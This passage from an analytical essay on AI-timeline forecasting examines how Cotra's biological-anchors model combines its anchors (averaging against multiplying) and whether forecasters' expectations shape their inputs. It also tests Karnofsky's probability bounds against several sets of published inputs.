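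The researcher conceded needing much better support for the premise that human technology falls short of nature by roughly the same factor in many fields. The case for it rested on an eight-page document. Testing it would take more comparisons between technology and nature, including some for 1950 or 2000 to see whether the gap stays constant. Cotra's efficiency multiplier, which accounts for most of the difference between her date and Hobbhahn's, also relies on a comparison of this kind.

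The researcher also disagreed with Alexander about why the forecast was too late, attributing most of the error to feedback from AI-assisted research, which the forecast left out. But Alexander notes that adding this feedback brought Davidson's median only to 2043, and that the feedback had barely begun to affect real progress by early 2026.

### Averaging anchors or multiplying them

In an April 2020 review, David Roodman objected to how Cotra combined the anchors. She averaged their probability distributions, which treats the anchors as competing hypotheses. Roodman thought this discarded information, because all the anchors are supposed to measure the same quantity. The Bayesian way to combine several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their distributions and rescale the result so that the total probability is 1.

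Two bell curves show the difference. Let one have its centre at 1e31 FLOP and the other at 1e38, the medians of the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors, and give each a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. With equal weights, both methods put the median midway between them, at about 3e34 FLOP. The standard deviations, in orders of magnitude, are very different:

averaged: √(2² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.0

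multiplied: 1 ÷ √(1/2² + 1/2²) ≈ 1.4

The 3.5 is the distance from each centre to the midpoint, and it widens the averaged curve but not the multiplied one. The averaged curve has two humps, and the multiplied curve has a single peak between them, at a value that is unlikely under both anchors. Roodman found this strange but explained that the peak is the least unlikely value given both measurements.

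The choice of method also changes how much the weights matter. If the low anchor's weight rises from 50% to 60%, the median of the average falls by 1.6 orders of magnitude, because little probability lies in the dip between the two peaks. The product weights each curve only by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. Narrowing the low curve until it supplies 60% of the precision moves the median by only 0.7 orders of magnitude. Under steady growth, the first shift changes the forecast by about four years and the second by less than two.

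Several readers thought that Roodman had misunderstood the anchors. A horizon of seconds and a horizon of years can't both describe the first transformative model, so multiplying their distributions has no clear meaning. Averaging the distributions is the standard Bayesian method for competing hypotheses. Their objection is convincing for the three horizon ranges but weaker for the brain-based and evolution anchors, which could be rough measurements of the same requirement.

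One reader suggested instead using the earliest date if the anchors describe different routes to transformative AI and any one of them would be enough, and the latest date if AI has to pass every threshold.

| Rule for combining the two curves | Median requirement (FLOP) | Width of the 90% range, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average them | 3e34 | 12.1 |
| Multiply them | 3e34 | 4.7 |
| Take the cheaper | 1e31 | 6.5 |
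| Take the more expensive | 1e38 | 6.5 |

(The last two rows assume that the curves are independent.)

Every row uses the same curves, but the medians differ by up to seven orders of magnitude, or about 17 years under steady growth. The combination rule is therefore another input, and no re-run of Cotra's model has varied it.

Roodman wanted forecasters to look for the most plausible way to reconcile the anchors rather than multiply them mechanically. His own attempt led him to a single framework with two levels of training. The inner level is the training of one network, which corresponds to an animal learning during its life. The outer level is the search for a good design, which evolution carries out in nature and researchers carry out in AI.

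*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* raises a different problem with averaging. A rough estimate made by multiplying five guesses can be quite accurate if each guess is off by about a factor of two. The errors partly cancel, leaving a typical error of √5 × 0.3, or 0.67 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 4.7. This works only if every guess is reasonably close, but the horizon length alone ranges over nine orders of magnitude.

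The essay also rejects Alexander's defence that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. It gives the example of an economist who forecasts ordinary growth but assigns a 10% chance to the return of Christ and another 10% to the arrival of generous aliens. These extremes might cancel, but a government would still have good reason to distrust the rest of the forecast. The essay presents the evolution anchor as a similar warning, since over 90% of its computation takes place in nematodes. The comparison is unfair to Cotra in one respect, because she used the anchor as an amount of computation that would very probably be enough, not as the amount she expected AI to need.

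### Do the inputs come from the answer?

Yudkowsky suspects that the answer people expect influences their choice of inputs. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he cites a rule he credits to Charles Platt, that AI forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast had a median of 2050, which fits the rule. In the essay's imagined dialogue, Open Philanthropy mentions its estimate of algorithmic progress, and Yudkowsky replies that he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" had produced the figure of thirty years.

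Yudkowsky challenged Kokotajlo's median of about 2030 because of the same suspicion. If one method can produce 2030 or 2050 equally well, he asked, why not admit that the intuition comes first? Kokotajlo believed that the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure. He also defended fitting models to intuitions to some extent, because a model helps him state his intuitions precisely and sometimes leads him to correct them.

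Another participant compared the model to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several factors. Drake's original inputs gave anything from 1,000 to 100 million. A range this wide shows that the inputs are poorly known, but not that the equation is wrong.

A commenter on Alexander's 2026 essay made a milder accusation against Cotra. The commenter suggested that if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have adjusted other inputs to keep a reasonable-sounding date, without intending to deceive anyone. Alexander replied that only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, so she had little freedom with that input. He added that her date would still have been far too late if she had rounded the study's result in the other direction.

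The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 update lists about five reasons for an earlier date, none of which is simply faster algorithmic progress, so she must have had other ways to reach an earlier date in 2020. For example, an efficiency multiplier of one instead of ten would have brought her median to about 2040. But the fact that she could have reached an earlier date is not evidence that she had a motive to avoid it. The commenter also acknowledged that Cotra's update came before ChatGPT, and so before the largest change in general opinion.

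The charge is weaker for spending, prices and algorithmic progress, which people can check against records. The tournament's spending forecasts, for example, proved wrong within months. Nobody can check the training requirement until someone builds a transformative model, so that input depends most on intuition. If the other trends are faster, that intuition affects the forecast less, because each order of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by less.

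### Bounds instead of a date

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most criticisms of Cotra's model and defends a more modest use for it. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature, Cotra's model leaves out influences that will almost certainly matter, such as the difficulty of finding training data and the possibility of a breakthrough in methods. Karnofsky uses the cost of training one huge model through trial and error on very long tasks to judge which probabilities are defensible, though he doesn't expect anyone to build transformative AI that way.

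| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's own probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

The argument for the lower limits is that once developers can afford an extremely expensive route to transformative AI, they will probably take it or find a cheaper one. Karnofsky expects them to be "swimming in compute" by 2060 and able to afford as much computation as the evolution anchor requires by 2100. They would also have had decades to solve other problems. He would have put the probability for 2060 at 60% to 65%, but he lowered it because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof.

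Yudkowsky doesn't accept that AI must be possible once the estimated amount of computation is affordable. In his dialogue, the imaginary Open Philanthropy suggests that its calculation gives at least a soft upper limit on the computation needed. He answers that a scaled-up GPT would probably stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3, in which case no amount of computation would be enough. His opponent objects that if the method might never work, he can't also call the forecast predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes that the objection has some merit. He now makes two separate claims, that we can learn very little about the date from the biological estimate and that his own view of AI leads him to expect an earlier one. Alexander observes that the scaling laws have mostly held since then, which is evidence against an early plateau.

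The cost argument for 2100 depends on how fast hardware prices fall. Barnett thought the forecast reached such extreme amounts of computation this century mainly because Cotra assumed that prices would fall quickly. He doubted that assumption, which was reasonable given the figures available in early 2022. With Cotra's original price of computation and her other trends and ceilings, a developer can afford the evolution anchor's median in 2078. If prices instead halve every 3.5 years, the date becomes 2096, and if they halve every four years, it falls after 2100.

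Faster algorithmic progress has a much larger effect in the other direction. On the central path, if algorithmic efficiency triples every year without a ceiling, even the evolution anchor's median becomes affordable in about 2040. But that would require a total gain of more than two-billion-fold since 2020, and nobody has measured progress close to that scale.

The inputs that people have defended give another test of Karnofsky's ranges.

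| Inputs to Cotra's model | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Karnofsky's range* | *10% to 50%* | *25% to 75%* | *33% to 90%* |
| Cotra, conservative | 2% | About 23% | 60% |
| Cotra, best guess | 18% | About 56% | About 80% |
| Cotra, aggressive | 45% | Over 60% | 90% |
| Hobbhahn, best guess | 50% | Over 75% | 75% to 90% |
| Hobbhahn, aggressive | About 67% | Over 75% | 75% to 90% |
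| Tournament, median | About 8% | About 28% | 60% |
| Tournament, most conservative | Under 7% | Probably under 20% | Under 50% |

(Approximate figures come from straight lines between published points.)

The range for 2100 holds up best. Only the most conservative tournament inputs could give a result below it, and the unassigned 10% keeps every version from exceeding its upper limit. Karnofsky wrote that every way of running the analysis pointed to transformative AI this century. Barnett replied that this was only barely true, because he read the conservative median as 2100. Cotra's summary puts that median at about 2090.

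The lower limit of 25% for 2060 holds up reasonably well. Cotra's conservative scenario falls a couple of percentage points below it, and the tournament run that falls clearly below it depends on spending forecasts that had proved wrong by 2023. Hobbhahn's inputs give a result above the upper limit.

For 2036, inputs that have been defended give results both above and below the range, and the upper limit is harder to support than the lower one. The cost argument doesn't imply the upper limit, because it shows only when computation will no longer be an obstacle. Karnofsky based the limit on his impression that too many uncertain things would have to go right in 15 years, including the training data, the environments and the length of the tasks. Cotra's own anchors now give a result above it, with no change to the training requirement. With threefold algorithmic progress and no ceiling, the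 path that stands in for the full model's median crosses in 2034, which puts the chance by 2036 above 50%.
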